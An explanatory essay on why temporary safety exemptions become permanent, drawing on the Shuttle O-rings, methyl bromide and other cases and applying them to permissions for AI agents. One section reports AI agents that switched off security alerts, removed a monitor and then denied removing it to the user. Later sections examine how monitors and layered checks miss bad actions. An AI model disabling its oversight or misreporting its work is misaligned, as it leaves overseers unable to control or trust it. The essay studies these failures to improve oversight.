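Hospital staff may have needed the exceptional route because the normal rules did not match how they shared patient care, so the finding does not mean that they were reading records out of curiosity. If so, the hospital should have changed the rules. Until a hospital does that, frequent exceptions make misuse harder to find, because an auditor has to pick out a few improper uses from many routine ones. Auditors face the same difficulty with an AI agent's requests when nearly all of them are harmless.

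The hospital system at least logged the exceptions, so Røstad and Edsberg could discover that they had become routine. A user who gives an agent a standing permission decides only once. The software may still record every later command, but no one can tell from those records which commands the user would have refused.

### Exemptions that an agent infers

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing internal programming work had weakened safety monitoring without permission. In both cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent considered whether to preserve the monitoring but took a routine instruction as permission to weaken it.

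In the first case, on 3 October, a user told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. The agent later treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new system. It removed the program's monitor so that the result would match an existing example, then told the user it had not removed it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

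An agent can therefore act on an exemption that nobody granted. The instruction about messages was reasonable and applied to one search, but the agent extended it to a different task and to alerts the user had not mentioned. Nobody had set a limit or an end date for this exemption because nobody knew it existed. It would not appear in a list of saved permissions either, so clearing the list would not end the exemption. In the second case, asking the agent would not have revealed the change, because the agent denied it.

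Anthropic found a similar error in the model that reviews actions in auto mode. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat approval of one action as consent to a similar one later. That approval would then work as a standing permission, even though the user never chose "don't ask again".

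Software can enforce some limits regardless of how an agent interprets its instructions. In Claude Code, for example, the software applies the permission rules, so the model cannot bypass a rule by misreading a request. But the rules only cover what their author thought to include. An agent with permission to edit a program's files can usually edit the code that connects the program to its monitor, unless a separate rule protects that code.

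OpenAI does not yet know why its agents weakened the monitoring. It has suggested a "benign" explanation, that the agents may have been too persistent in carrying out their tasks, but it is also developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. If the agents were too persistent, more precise instructions should prevent many of these cases. Such instructions would help much less with an agent that tends to evade monitoring, because it could look for an excuse in almost any instruction.

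## Why some exemptions lasted and others ended

The table compares twelve exemptions from the eight cases.

| Exemption | Who grants it | Stated term | If nobody decides by the end | Who must show what | Cap | Public count | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle launches despite the O-ring constraint | Booster manager | One flight | Launch stays blocked | Manager: the problem will not occur | None | None before the accident | Six waivers, then a mistaken closure |
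| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Parties to the treaty | One year | Lapses | Government: no feasible substitute | Tonnes per year | Yes | Zero in 2026 |
| Lead solder | European Commission | Up to five years for most equipment | Continues if a company has applied | Applicant: no reliable substitute | None | Not of use | In force since 2006, narrowed in 2025 |
| US research tax credit | Congress | About two years | Lapses, but Congress often backdated the revival | Nobody | None | Of extensions | Permanent since 2015 |
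| Section 702 surveillance | Congress | Days to six years | Lapses, but court orders run on | Nobody | None | Of targets | Lapsed in June 2026; surveillance continues |
| EU message scanning | Parliament and Council | 20 months to three years | Lapses | Companies and governments: report data | None | Incomplete | Lapsed in April 2026, back in July |
| French video analysis | Parliament | 22 months at first | Lapses | A committee evaluates the trial | None | One evaluation | Lapsed in 2025, later revived |
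| Extra time for federal AI | OMB | Up to one year | Agency must comply or stop | Agency: reasons and a plan | None | Yes | A later deadline for everyone replaced it |
| Zoox's driverless cars | NHTSA | Two years | Continues if Zoox applies in time | Zoox: equal overall safety | 2,500 vehicles a year | Of grants | Runs to July 2028 |
| Doctronic's prescriptions in Utah | State AI office and the relevant agency | Up to 12 months | Lapses | Company: results before lighter review | Two extensions | Of agreements | First term over, result unclear |
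| Internet access in AISI's cyber tests | AISI itself | None | Continues | Nobody, until the incidents | None | None | Staff must now justify it |
| An AI agent's saved permission | The user | None | Continues | Nobody | None | None | Probably still in force in most cases |

The methyl bromide exemption is the only one in the table known to have ended as planned. Someone other than the holder decided on it, the holder had to prove its need, a cap limited the amount, and the total was public. One case isn't enough to tell which of these features mattered. Zoox's exemption has similar features and comes up for renewal in 2028, but NHTSA may have changed the standards by then.

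### Defaults and status quo bias

An exemption is more likely to last if it continues until somebody stops it, but one that lapses by default can also last. The lead solder exemption stayed in force for more than five years past its end dates while officials considered applications. The research tax credit lapsed unless Congress acted, and Congress renewed it often enough to keep it going for most of 34 years.

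Even people who do make a decision tend to favour the arrangement they already have. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested this tendency on 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and Harvard. Some students read that they had inherited money and had to choose among several investments. Others read that they had inherited a portfolio, with much of it already in one of those investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Each investment was the existing one in some versions of the problem. Across a range of such problems, students chose an option more often when it was the existing arrangement.

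Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated the size of status quo bias with an imagined election between two candidates who would split the vote evenly if neither were the incumbent. Their results implied that an incumbent would win by 59% to 41%. The bias was weaker among people with a strong preference and stronger when there were more options. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original problems in two preregistered experiments with 627 Americans in total, and found strong support for the bias in three of the four.

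An official reviewing an old exemption is like the students who inherited a portfolio. The rule is still the legal norm, but after five years everyone works under the exemption, so restoring the rule looks like the change. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected status quo bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people have defended their past choices in public and colleagues press them to stick with those choices. They also pointed out that in daily life people may not notice they have a choice. This can happen to a programmer who never sees the list of saved permissions.

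The experiments are better evidence that people tend to favour the status quo than of how strongly this tendency affects regulators, because the students' choices were hypothetical. The methyl bromide reviews also count against the tendency as a general explanation. The expert committee started each review from the last approved amount, which should have favoured the status quo, but the total fell almost every year.

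### Concentrated benefits and sunk costs

The holder of an exemption often gains a lot from it, while the risk is spread thinly across people who may not know the exemption exists. The usual source on the effects of this imbalance is the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 work. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) applies his idea to argue that a policy costs each citizen too little to make organizing against it worthwhile, so only the beneficiary lobbies. This fits the tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers well, since its frequent renewals gave lobbyists steady work. But it doesn't explain why the methyl bromide exemptions ended, even though growers gained from the gas and everyone shared the risk from damage to the ozone layer.

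Coate and Morris also point out that lobbying may explain why farmers have a subsidy, but not why having it last year makes them more likely to have it now. Farmers organized well enough to keep a subsidy could presumably have won it this year even if it had never existed.

They argue that people invest in reliance on a policy and then have more to lose if it ends. Suppose a company earns 10 a year from its ordinary product and could earn 14 from one that it can sell only under an exemption. Switching production costs 3 in either direction. Before the company switches, the exemption is worth 1 to it, because it would earn 14, pay 3 and give up 10. After it switches, losing the exemption would reduce its earnings from 14 to 7, because it would earn 10 and pay 3 to switch back. The exemption is now worth 7, so the company will lobby much harder to keep it than it would have to get it.

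The investment also changes the official's decision, because ending the exemption now forces the company to pay for another switch. Refusing a renewal therefore wastes more than refusing the original request would have. In Coate and Morris's model, this effect disappears if switching is free, and they expect policies to last longer when people have sunk more money into them.

The Shuttle fits this prediction. By late August 1985 Thiokol had listed 43 possible designs for a better field joint, according to the Rogers Commission, but a Thiokol supervisor warned that some of the good long-term solutions would take several years. NASA already had boosters of the old design and a schedule that depended on them.

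Investment does not explain why saved permissions for AI agents last, because a user can delete one in a moment and lose only convenience. Investment can also help end an exemption. Governments had to support research on substitutes for methyl bromide to get another year's exemption, and that spending made the exemption easier to end.

### A clean record taken as proof

Shuttle managers treated each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. A member of the Rogers Commission suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, that the criteria for flying had risen as the damage got worse. Mulloy agreed that they had for the joint whose primary ring never sealed. By then, engineers had lowered their estimate of the worst possible erosion to 0.070 inches. That ring had lost 0.171 inches, but the top-level review in July 1985 did not mention the discrepancy. After the second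 accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board again criticized NASA for "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices".

A good safety record can be useful if someone checks what it applies to. In March 1984 George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, told Mulloy that more than a thousand joints on the Titan rocket had flown without a failure, but he thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail, partly because its second ring might not always work.

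An exemption can last without a good record. The French Parliament extended the video experiment despite a disappointing evaluation, and the EU renewed its message-scanning exemption although the Commission's reviews lacked much of the data needed to judge it. Supporters of both could argue that the danger was serious enough to keep trying.

### Demands for equal treatment

ACUS advises agencies to treat similar applicants alike unless there are extenuating circumstances, and warns that exempting only some of them can be biased or appear so. This advice is fair, but it lets similar applicants cite earlier exemptions as a reason to grant theirs.

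The eight cases provide little evidence for this cause. The closest fit is the extra time for federal AI, which OMB first granted case by case and then gave to every agency. But a change of administration explains that expansion better than complaints from agencies that had missed out do. The methyl bromide process limited such claims by judging each crop and place separately.

A case outside the eight is clearer. American truck and bus drivers with poor sight in one eye needed a federal exemption to drive across state lines. To get one, they had to have driven within a state for three years with the condition. Some states gave no vision waivers, so drivers who lived there could not easily gain the experience. When the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) replaced the exemptions with a permanent standard, it dropped the experience requirement and cited this problem as one reason.

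### Nobody with the time or duty to end it

An exemption can also last because nobody does the work that would make it unnecessary. In April 1984 NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of the booster joints. Thiokol's answer was due by the end of May, but the company sent only a plan, and the final response took another 15 months. Its repair team of eight to ten engineers struggled to get help from other departments. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. When Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problems two months later, with the repair unfinished, one commissioner concluded that somebody had not wanted "to be bothered with flight-by-flight reviews".

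NASA's later reduction in waivers supports this explanation. At least five outside groups had criticized the waiver system, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, but the number of waivers fell sharply only when NASA reviewed every one. Many covered unused parts, and nobody had a reason to defend those.

A court, congressional committees and privacy groups all watched Section 702 closely, but it still lasted for 18 years because enough members of Congress wanted it. Assigning someone to review exemptions is therefore most likely to remove those that nobody much wants. It will do less about exemptions with determined supporters, unless the reviewer can also refuse them.

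### When the rule was wrong

An exemption may last because the rule was wrong, though all these explanations make permanence look like a failure. People who work under an exemption produce evidence that the people who wrote the rule did not have. If the rule proves unnecessary, enforcing it would cost money without making anyone safer. Keeping the exemption temporary also burdens its holders, who must keep applying and cannot plan with confidence. A critic who assumes that every lasting exemption is a mistake may be favouring the rule simply because it came first.

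ACUS accepts part of this argument in its advice on repeated waivers. It also notes that poor compliance can be a sign that a rule needs amending. But people ignore good rules too when nobody enforces them.

For the truck drivers, making the exemption permanent was a way of correcting the original rule. FMCSA had granted vision exemptions individually since 1998, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. By 2022, 1,967 drivers held one, and about 1,800 others still qualified through an earlier study. FMCSA's *Qualifications of Drivers Vision Standard* (2022) replaced both arrangements with an alternative standard. A driver must see well enough with the better eye, recognize the colours of traffic signals, and have a stable condition they have had time to adapt to. After an eye specialist examines the driver, a medical examiner can certify them for up to a year. Most drivers who qualify for the first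 time must also pass a road test given by their employer.

FMCSA's proposal drew relevant comments from 65 people and organizations. Forty-five generally supported it, many because they thought the evidence showed that drivers with one good eye were safe. The other 20 included the American Trucking Associations and a college of occupational physicians, and a common objection was that the data were inconclusive. A board of medical experts reviewed the comments from medical professionals. It accepted most of the medical proposals but wanted a field of vision of 120 degrees in the better eye, while FMCSA kept its proposed 70. The agency expected no harm to safety and noted that no safety organization had commented, though this is weak evidence that such groups agreed.

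The exempt drivers' record also does not fully justify the new standard, because those drivers had at least three years' experience with their condition and the new standard admits people without that experience. Even a perfect record would not show that less experienced drivers are equally safe. The road test is meant to fill that gap, but a single test covers many fewer situations than three years on the road.

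The driver case still differs from drift, in which people get used to less protection without anyone deciding it is enough. FMCSA publicly reopened the rule itself and had to answer its opponents, whereas Shuttle managers relaxed their standard over a series of internal flight reviews.

Another sign of drift is that managers change a limit to fit the latest result. A Shuttle flight tests a limit on acceptable damage if managers set the limit before the flight and ground the Shuttle when the damage exceeds it. If they raise the limit instead, only an accident can show that the original limit was right.

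It also helps to ask whether officials would grant the exemption today to someone who had never had it. This resembles the neutral version of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, in which no option was already in place. For lead solder, the Commission would probably still exempt the uses that have no reliable substitute, but not the manufacturers who use the solder without needing it. The exemption was therefore a correction for some holders and drift for others. Asking the question will not always remove the bias toward the current arrangement, because the reviewer still knows what that arrangement is. Samuelson and Zeckhauser saw no obvious remedy except to urge people to weigh all the options evenly.

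### Counting the exemptions that ended

Researchers rarely study exemptions that lapse quietly, so the eight cases cannot show how often exemptions become permanent. This also makes it hard to test why some lasted. Lapsed exemptions may have had equally determined lobbyists, equally large investments and equally clean records, in which case none of these would explain why others lasted. A proper test would follow every exemption in a programme, including those that officials refused or holders gave up.

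Studies of temporary laws are more relevant to whether exemptions last. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that temporary laws grew from 3.49% of the laws passed in Israel's first parliament to 15.41% in its nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, which contradicts the common belief that legislatures almost always renew them. But few temporary laws are exemptions from safety rules, and some may have expired because a permanent law replaced them.

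A US programme has exemption decisions that can be counted, although it concerns fuel rather than safety. Refiners must meet annual requirements for blending biofuels, and small refineries can petition the EPA for an exemption for a particular year. The table combines four rounds of decisions, using figures from NACS's *EPA Acts on Petitions for Small Refinery Exemptions* (2025), Tamborrino's *EPA issues decisions on 16 small refinery exemption requests* (2025), Heller's *EPA allows new exemptions from biofuel mandate* (2026) and the EPA's announcement of 31 August (EPA, 2026).

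| Decisions announced | Petitions | Full exemption | Partial exemption | Denied | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 175 | 63 | 77 | 28 | 7 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 August 2026 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 231 | 84 | 102 | 33 | 12 |

The EPA granted at least part of the exemption in 186 of 231 cases, or about 81%. These totals do not separate first requests from repeated ones, so they do not show how many refineries kept needing exemptions. They also leave out refineries that did not apply, either because they could comply or expected a refusal.

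Methyl bromide exemptions kept shrinking even when the parties approved every request in full, so a high approval rate does not by itself mean that exemptions are becoming permanent. To measure how often refinery exemptions persist, the EPA would have to report how many refineries exempted one year applied again the next.

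## How accumulated exemptions weaken a safeguard

The number of exemptions in force at once also depends on the share that officials renew. A small rise in that share can multiply the number in force, because the average exemption then lasts much longer.

### The number in force

Suppose a company grants its AI agents ten new exemptions a month. Each lasts three months, and managers renew 80% of those that reach their end date, however old they are. Once the total levels off, 30 exemptions are in their first term, ten from each of the last three months. Another 24 (80% of 30) are in their second term, an average of 19.2 are in their third, and so on. The total is 30 + 24 + 19.2 + … = 150 active exemptions.

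If a company grants g exemptions a month, each for a term of T months with a probability r of renewal, the number in force settles at gT/(1 − r). The average exemption lasts T/(1 − r) months, which is 15 months in this example. If managers renew 95% instead of 80%, the average rises to 60 months and the number in force quadruples to 600, even though the company grants new exemptions at the same rate and for the same term.

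| Renewal policy | After one year | After five years | Long-run number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No renewals | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 80% renewed, limit of two terms | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 80% renewed | 89 | 148 | 150 |
| 95% renewed | 111 | 385 | 600 |
| No end date | 120 | 600 | Keeps growing |

After one year, a company that renews 95% of its exemptions has only about 25% more of them than one that renews 80%, so the total gives little warning. The renewal rate is a better early sign because the company can calculate it as soon as the first exemption terms end.

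A limit of two terms keeps the number of exemptions at 54 only if holders cannot reapply for the same exemption as if it were new. If everyone who would have received a third term did that, the number would return to 150. OMB's ban on renewing its 2024 extensions had a similar gap, since a later memo gave every agency more time.

Shorter terms help only if managers refuse more renewal requests over the same period. With one-month terms and an 80% renewal rate, the number of active exemptions would be 50. But managers might renew about 93% each month, which compounds to 80% over three months, and the number would then be about 140.

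The formula treats the renewal rate as fixed, but the rate can rise as exemptions accumulate. With 150 exemptions in force, 50 come up for renewal each month. With 600 in force, 200 come up each month, so the same staff have a quarter of the time to review each one and may approve a larger share.

The formula also assumes that every exemption has the same chance of renewal. Suppose half of the new exemptions meet a temporary need and managers renew 65% of them each time, while the other half meet a lasting need and managers renew 95%. The average renewal rate for new exemptions is still 80%, but about 343 exemptions are in force because the long-lived ones accumulate.

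### One check with exemptions

The number of exemptions doesn't measure how much protection a company has lost, since one exemption might cover a rare command while another covers half of an agent's work. NASA's waiver counts had the same weakness, because many waivers were for parts that no longer flew.

Suppose a check catches 95% of the bad actions it examines. If the company exempts 10% of all actions, and bad actions are as common among these as among the rest, the check misses every bad action in the exempt 10% and 5% of those in the other 90%. The overall miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5% (10% + 90% × 5%), but a test of the check on its own would still show a 95% catch rate. Improving the check to catch 99% of the bad actions it examines would only reduce the overall miss rate to 10.9%.

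The result changes if the exempt actions are safer or riskier than average. The miss rate stays at 5% if none of the bad actions are exempt, but rises to 33.5% if 30% of them are. Anthropic tries to exempt the safer actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Tools that only read or search skip the second model's review, and so do edits to a project's own files, which users can check and undo.

People do not always choose exemptions carefully. Programmers, for example, can switch off unwanted warnings from automated tools that flag likely defects. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) found that false alarms accounted for only a minor share of these exemptions, and that a significant number left programmers with problems to fix later.

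People also seem to oversee AI agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws. Mistakes in complex work may be harder to notice, though complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous.

A real check's miss rate is also uncertain. The reviewing model in auto mode missed 17% of the 52 real overreaching actions described earlier, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Under the same assumptions, exempting a tenth of actions would raise these rates to about 25% and 15%.

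### Several checks

Companies often use several checks so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose an agent's actions pass through three independent checks that each miss 10% of bad actions. A bad action gets past all three only 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%).

Now suppose the company exempts 5% of actions from each check. If the same 5% skip all three checks, about 5.1% of bad actions get through, roughly 50 times as many as before. If each check's exemptions are independent of the others', each check misses 14.5% of bad actions (5% + 95% × 10%), and about 0.3% get through all three.

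Each check exempts 5% of actions whether or not the exemptions overlap, so separate records for each check would look the same either way. To detect overlap, the company has to record which actions skip which checks. Overlap is likely because the reason for one exemption often applies to the others. OpenAI's cyber tests, for example, ran without several safeguards at once.

Checks can also share weaknesses when no exemptions have been granted. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes ten hypothetical safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is no safer than using one technique.

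In practice, failures often overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also cites a study of code from twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as expected from independent programs.

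Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether different checks on AI agents miss the same actions, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But two AI judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, nearly five times the expected 1.1%. If a company exempted 5% of actions from both judges, about 9.9% of bad actions would get through.

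Nobody in Yang's test adapted their actions to evade the checks, so the good result from combining the rules and the judge does not show how they would perform against an attacker. The rules also missed 52.9% of the bad actions in a collection from areas they were not designed for.

The results also depended on whether referrals to a human counted as catches. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions instead of blocking or allowing them, and five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on how such referrals were counted. A referral is a catch only if someone reviews it, so a company that has exempted its agents from human review should count it as a miss.

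### Measuring the baseline

A company can measure its actual level of protection as a baseline. It can use its logs to calculate what share of actions went through each check and what share skipped them all. It can also estimate how many bad actions get past every check by planting harmless imitations and counting how many the checks stop.

Anthropic has published a rough baseline for oversight of agents that customers built on its models. It estimated that 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, and that 73% of the actions had a human involved in some way. Claude made these estimates with limited information about the customers' systems, and the safeguards may not work. Repeating the measurement would still show whether oversight was growing or shrinking.

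The US Navy's experience shows how useful tracking such figures over time can be. Its crews need certifications in skills such as seamanship and air warfare. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), a report from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the share of expired certifications among cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan rose from 7% in January 2015 to 37% in June 2017. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications were at least five months out of date.

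In 2017, 17 sailors died in accidents at sea. The U.S. Navy later acknowledged that many ships had been operating under risk plans that let them sail without appropriate equipment and training. It cancelled all of these plans in October 2017 and began requiring several high-level approvals before a ship could operate uncertified. *Navy and Marine Corps* (Pendleton, 2018) reports that the share of expired certifications in Japan fell from 41% in September 2017 to 9% in November 2018.

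The stricter approvals do not explain all of the improvement, because the Navy also gave crews dedicated training time, which the ships in Japan had lacked. An expired certification also does not prove that a crew was unskilled. But anyone tracking the figure could have seen the baseline falling more than two years before the Navy restricted the waivers.

### What a clean record can establish

Managers may want to renew an exemption because nothing has gone wrong. The *rule of three* gives a rough limit on what they can conclude from this. After n trials without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/n.

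To derive the rule, suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.99% at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 299 clean trials are just enough to rule out a 1% failure rate at that confidence level. So 300 runs barely rule out one failure in a hundred, and they can't rule out slightly lower rates. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 1.5%, so one in a hundred remains possible. An agent that fails once in 150 runs would still have a 13% chance of a clean record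 after 300, and over the next 10,000 runs it would fail about 67 times.

By the same calculation, the Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger were consistent with a loss rate as high as almost 12% per flight, assuming the flights were independent trials with the same risk.

The true rate may be far lower than the bound. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no one in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make these effects look more common than they are. Kaur also argues that a clean test can be strong evidence against common failures. It is much weaker evidence against rare ones. For example, 520 clean trials are about three-quarters as likely at a failure rate of one in 1,000 as at one in 2,000, so they hardly help distinguish the two rates.

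Better measurements can partly make up for a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful response, even if none had appeared. They could then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast problems in up to about a thousand times as many questions.

A record can also look clean because nobody looked closely. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly side effects were monitored when a trial reports none. This matters especially for exemptions because the suspended check may be the one that would have found the incident. If a company notices only half of its agent's failures, the bound doubles to about 6/n, so 300 apparently clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 2%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance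 for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% is even less informative if the developer does not give the number of trials or explain its rounding.

For a task with several steps, the risk also depends on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers try each step ten times, and the agent always fails. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has finished, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts. Both calculations assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in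 real use than in the test, which the test cannot establish.

Agents and their tasks can also change while an exemption is in force. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and January 2026, about the length of one exemption term in the first example, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The checks can change too. When Yang requested a particular AI model as a judge, the provider supplied a different version for 50 of the 112 batches.

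Trials of an old version may provide little evidence about a new one. If a company updates its agent after 200 clean runs and then records another 100, a cautious reviewer would count only the last 100. This gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, instead of the 1% from counting all 300.

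## How to grant, limit, review and revoke an exemption for an AI agent

Repeated renewals can make a temporary exemption permanent, so the terms for ending an exemption matter at least as much as the terms for granting it. Public agencies and security teams have published advice on both, but most of it is based on experience rather than tests of which terms work.

### Existing guidance

In 2017 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that federal agencies set standards and procedures for approving waivers and exemptions. It also asked them to consider inviting public comment on both the standards and individual cases. According to The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions*, agencies should also announce in advance how long an exemption will last and explain their decisions.

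ACUS advises agencies to consider revising a rule after they approve many similar waivers. *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (Nielson, 2018), which draws on the study that accompanied this advice, gives an example from American mines. Safety rules ordinarily forbid miners to blow dust off themselves with pressurized air. After an outside company built a machine that does this safely, the mine-safety agency readily approved requests to use it. Nielson argues that many similar approvals suggest the rule itself needs review, partly because large companies can deal with a waiver process more easily than small ones. An agency that knows it can always waive a rule may also write the rule too broadly in the first place. A company that requires human approval for everything an AI agent does could make the same mistake.

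Nielson's survey of nine agencies found large differences in how often they granted requests. The mine-safety agency granted at least part of 23 of the 64 petitions it received in 2014, while the transit agency granted almost every waiver request. But the survey did not measure what happened after the grants, so it can't show which agency's procedures work better.

Organizations handle exceptions to their own security policies in similar ways. GitLab's *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process* requires compensating controls, an entry in a central log, and a new approved request for any extension. Texas A&M University asks applicants what would happen if it refused the exception, and its chief information security officer, not the head of the unit making the request, has the final say. Santa Clara University (2013) gives every exception an expiry date and checks before that date whether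 conditions have changed. These policies suggest that such terms are practical, but they are not evidence that the terms prevent exceptions from accumulating.

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to require human approval for high-impact actions. The agencies also advise that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. They illustrate this advice with invented scenarios, so it is expert judgement rather than a finding about what works.

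### Granting the exemption

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to write code for its search page. An engineer must approve each *deployment*, which puts a new version into live use. In March 2027, the search team is redesigning the page, which takes about 20 small deployments a day. The team asks to exempt the agent from approval for 30 days.

Many companies already merge some code changes without review. The blog post *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in which changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. It also cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders, in which 94% rated AI-written code as better than human-written code at the time of review, yet 78% reported more incidents traceable to it. As paddo points out, neither source links a missing review to a later failure. The survey also suggests that reviewers miss many faults.

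The shop could grant the exemption on the terms below. The last column shows whether each term rests on evidence or judgement.

| Term | Written exemption | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The redesign needs about 20 small deployments a day, and waiting for approval delays each by up to three hours. | Evidence: AISI's exemption for internet access outlasted its reason |
| Agent and task | The search agent may deploy code for the search page on weekdays. It may not touch payments, customer data, configuration, monitoring or permissions. | Evidence: broad wording let companies use lead solder without needing it |
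| Approver | The head of operations, whose staff deal with outages. | Evidence from the Columbia investigation |
| Compensating measures | A second AI model reviews each change. The new version goes to 1% of visitors for 30 minutes, and software restores the old version if errors double. An engineer from another team reads a random four deployments a day. | Some evidence for the second model; judgement for the rest |
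| End | Noon on 31 March, or the end of the redesign if that is sooner. The deployment system enforces the date. | Evidence from audits of expired authorizations |
| Renewal | One, for up to 30 days. The team must apply by 22 March, and operations must answer by 25 March. A new request for the same work counts as a renewal. | Judgement |
| Ceiling | At most 5% of the shop's daily deployments may skip approval. | Some evidence for a cap; judgement for the figure |
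| Model | The exemption ends if the agent's model changes. | Evidence: AISI's exemption came to cover stronger models |
| Other checks | The agent's changes must still pass the automated tests and the security scan. | Calculation, and tests of overlapping checks |
| Suspension | Approval resumes after three rollbacks in a day, one deployment outside the search page, any attempt to change monitoring or permissions, or a missed daily reading. | Judgement |
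| Way back | Two engineers remain available to approve deployments. The team tests the return to approval before the start and again in mid-March. | Judgement |
| No decision | The exemption lapses, even if a request is pending. | Mixed evidence |

The reason for an exemption has to be specific enough for someone to tell later whether it still holds. "Approvals slow the team down" would still be true in a year, but a reason tied to a redesign stops applying when the redesign ends.

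The permissions that the software gives the agent must also match the limits on the task. In December 2025 an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, interrupted a service that shows cloud customers their costs. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reported that the change involved did not require a second person's approval, although such changes normally do. Amazon blames a misconfigured role rather than AI, which would mean that the engineer involved was exempted by accident. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

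The shop excludes configuration from its exemption because a harmless-looking setting can stop a whole service. According to paddo, configuration changes, data changes and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year.

The head of operations does not gain from faster releases and has to deal with the consequences of bad ones. That makes a careless approval less likely but could also lead to too many refusals, so the search team needs a way to appeal. At GitLab, the legal department writes an opinion on the risks, and the chief executive and chief financial officer decide.

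Before approving the exemption, the head of operations should find out how much protection the shop would lose. Engineers may catch fewer bad changes than people assume. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people stopped far fewer of the dangerous commands than a second model did. The shop could plant 20 harmless faults in trial deployments and compare how many the engineers and the compensating measures each catch. Twenty faults are too few to prove that the two are equally good, but enough to reveal whether the compensating measures catch almost nothing. If the engineers do much worse than the compensating measures, the shop should consider changing its approval rule permanently.

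The compensating measures need to catch different kinds of fault. Releasing a version to 1% of visitors will reveal a crash, but probably not a security hole that causes no errors. The second model might catch the hole, though it could miss the same faults as the coding agent. The engineer's daily reading is a further check on both, but it happens after the code is live.

### Limiting it

A written end date does not end an exemption by itself. US federal computer systems need a formal authorization to operate, and auditors have repeatedly found systems running without a current one. HSToday reported that the Department of Homeland Security ran 79 unclassified systems on expired authorizations in fiscal year 2016. Federal News Network reported that another audit of the department found 136, including some secret and top-secret systems. The Department of the Interior's Office of Inspector General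 reviewed 38 systems and found nine that lacked an authorization or were missing annual audits or assurance statements. These audits show that officials can let a deadline pass while a system keeps running, although a late authorization does not make the system unsafe.

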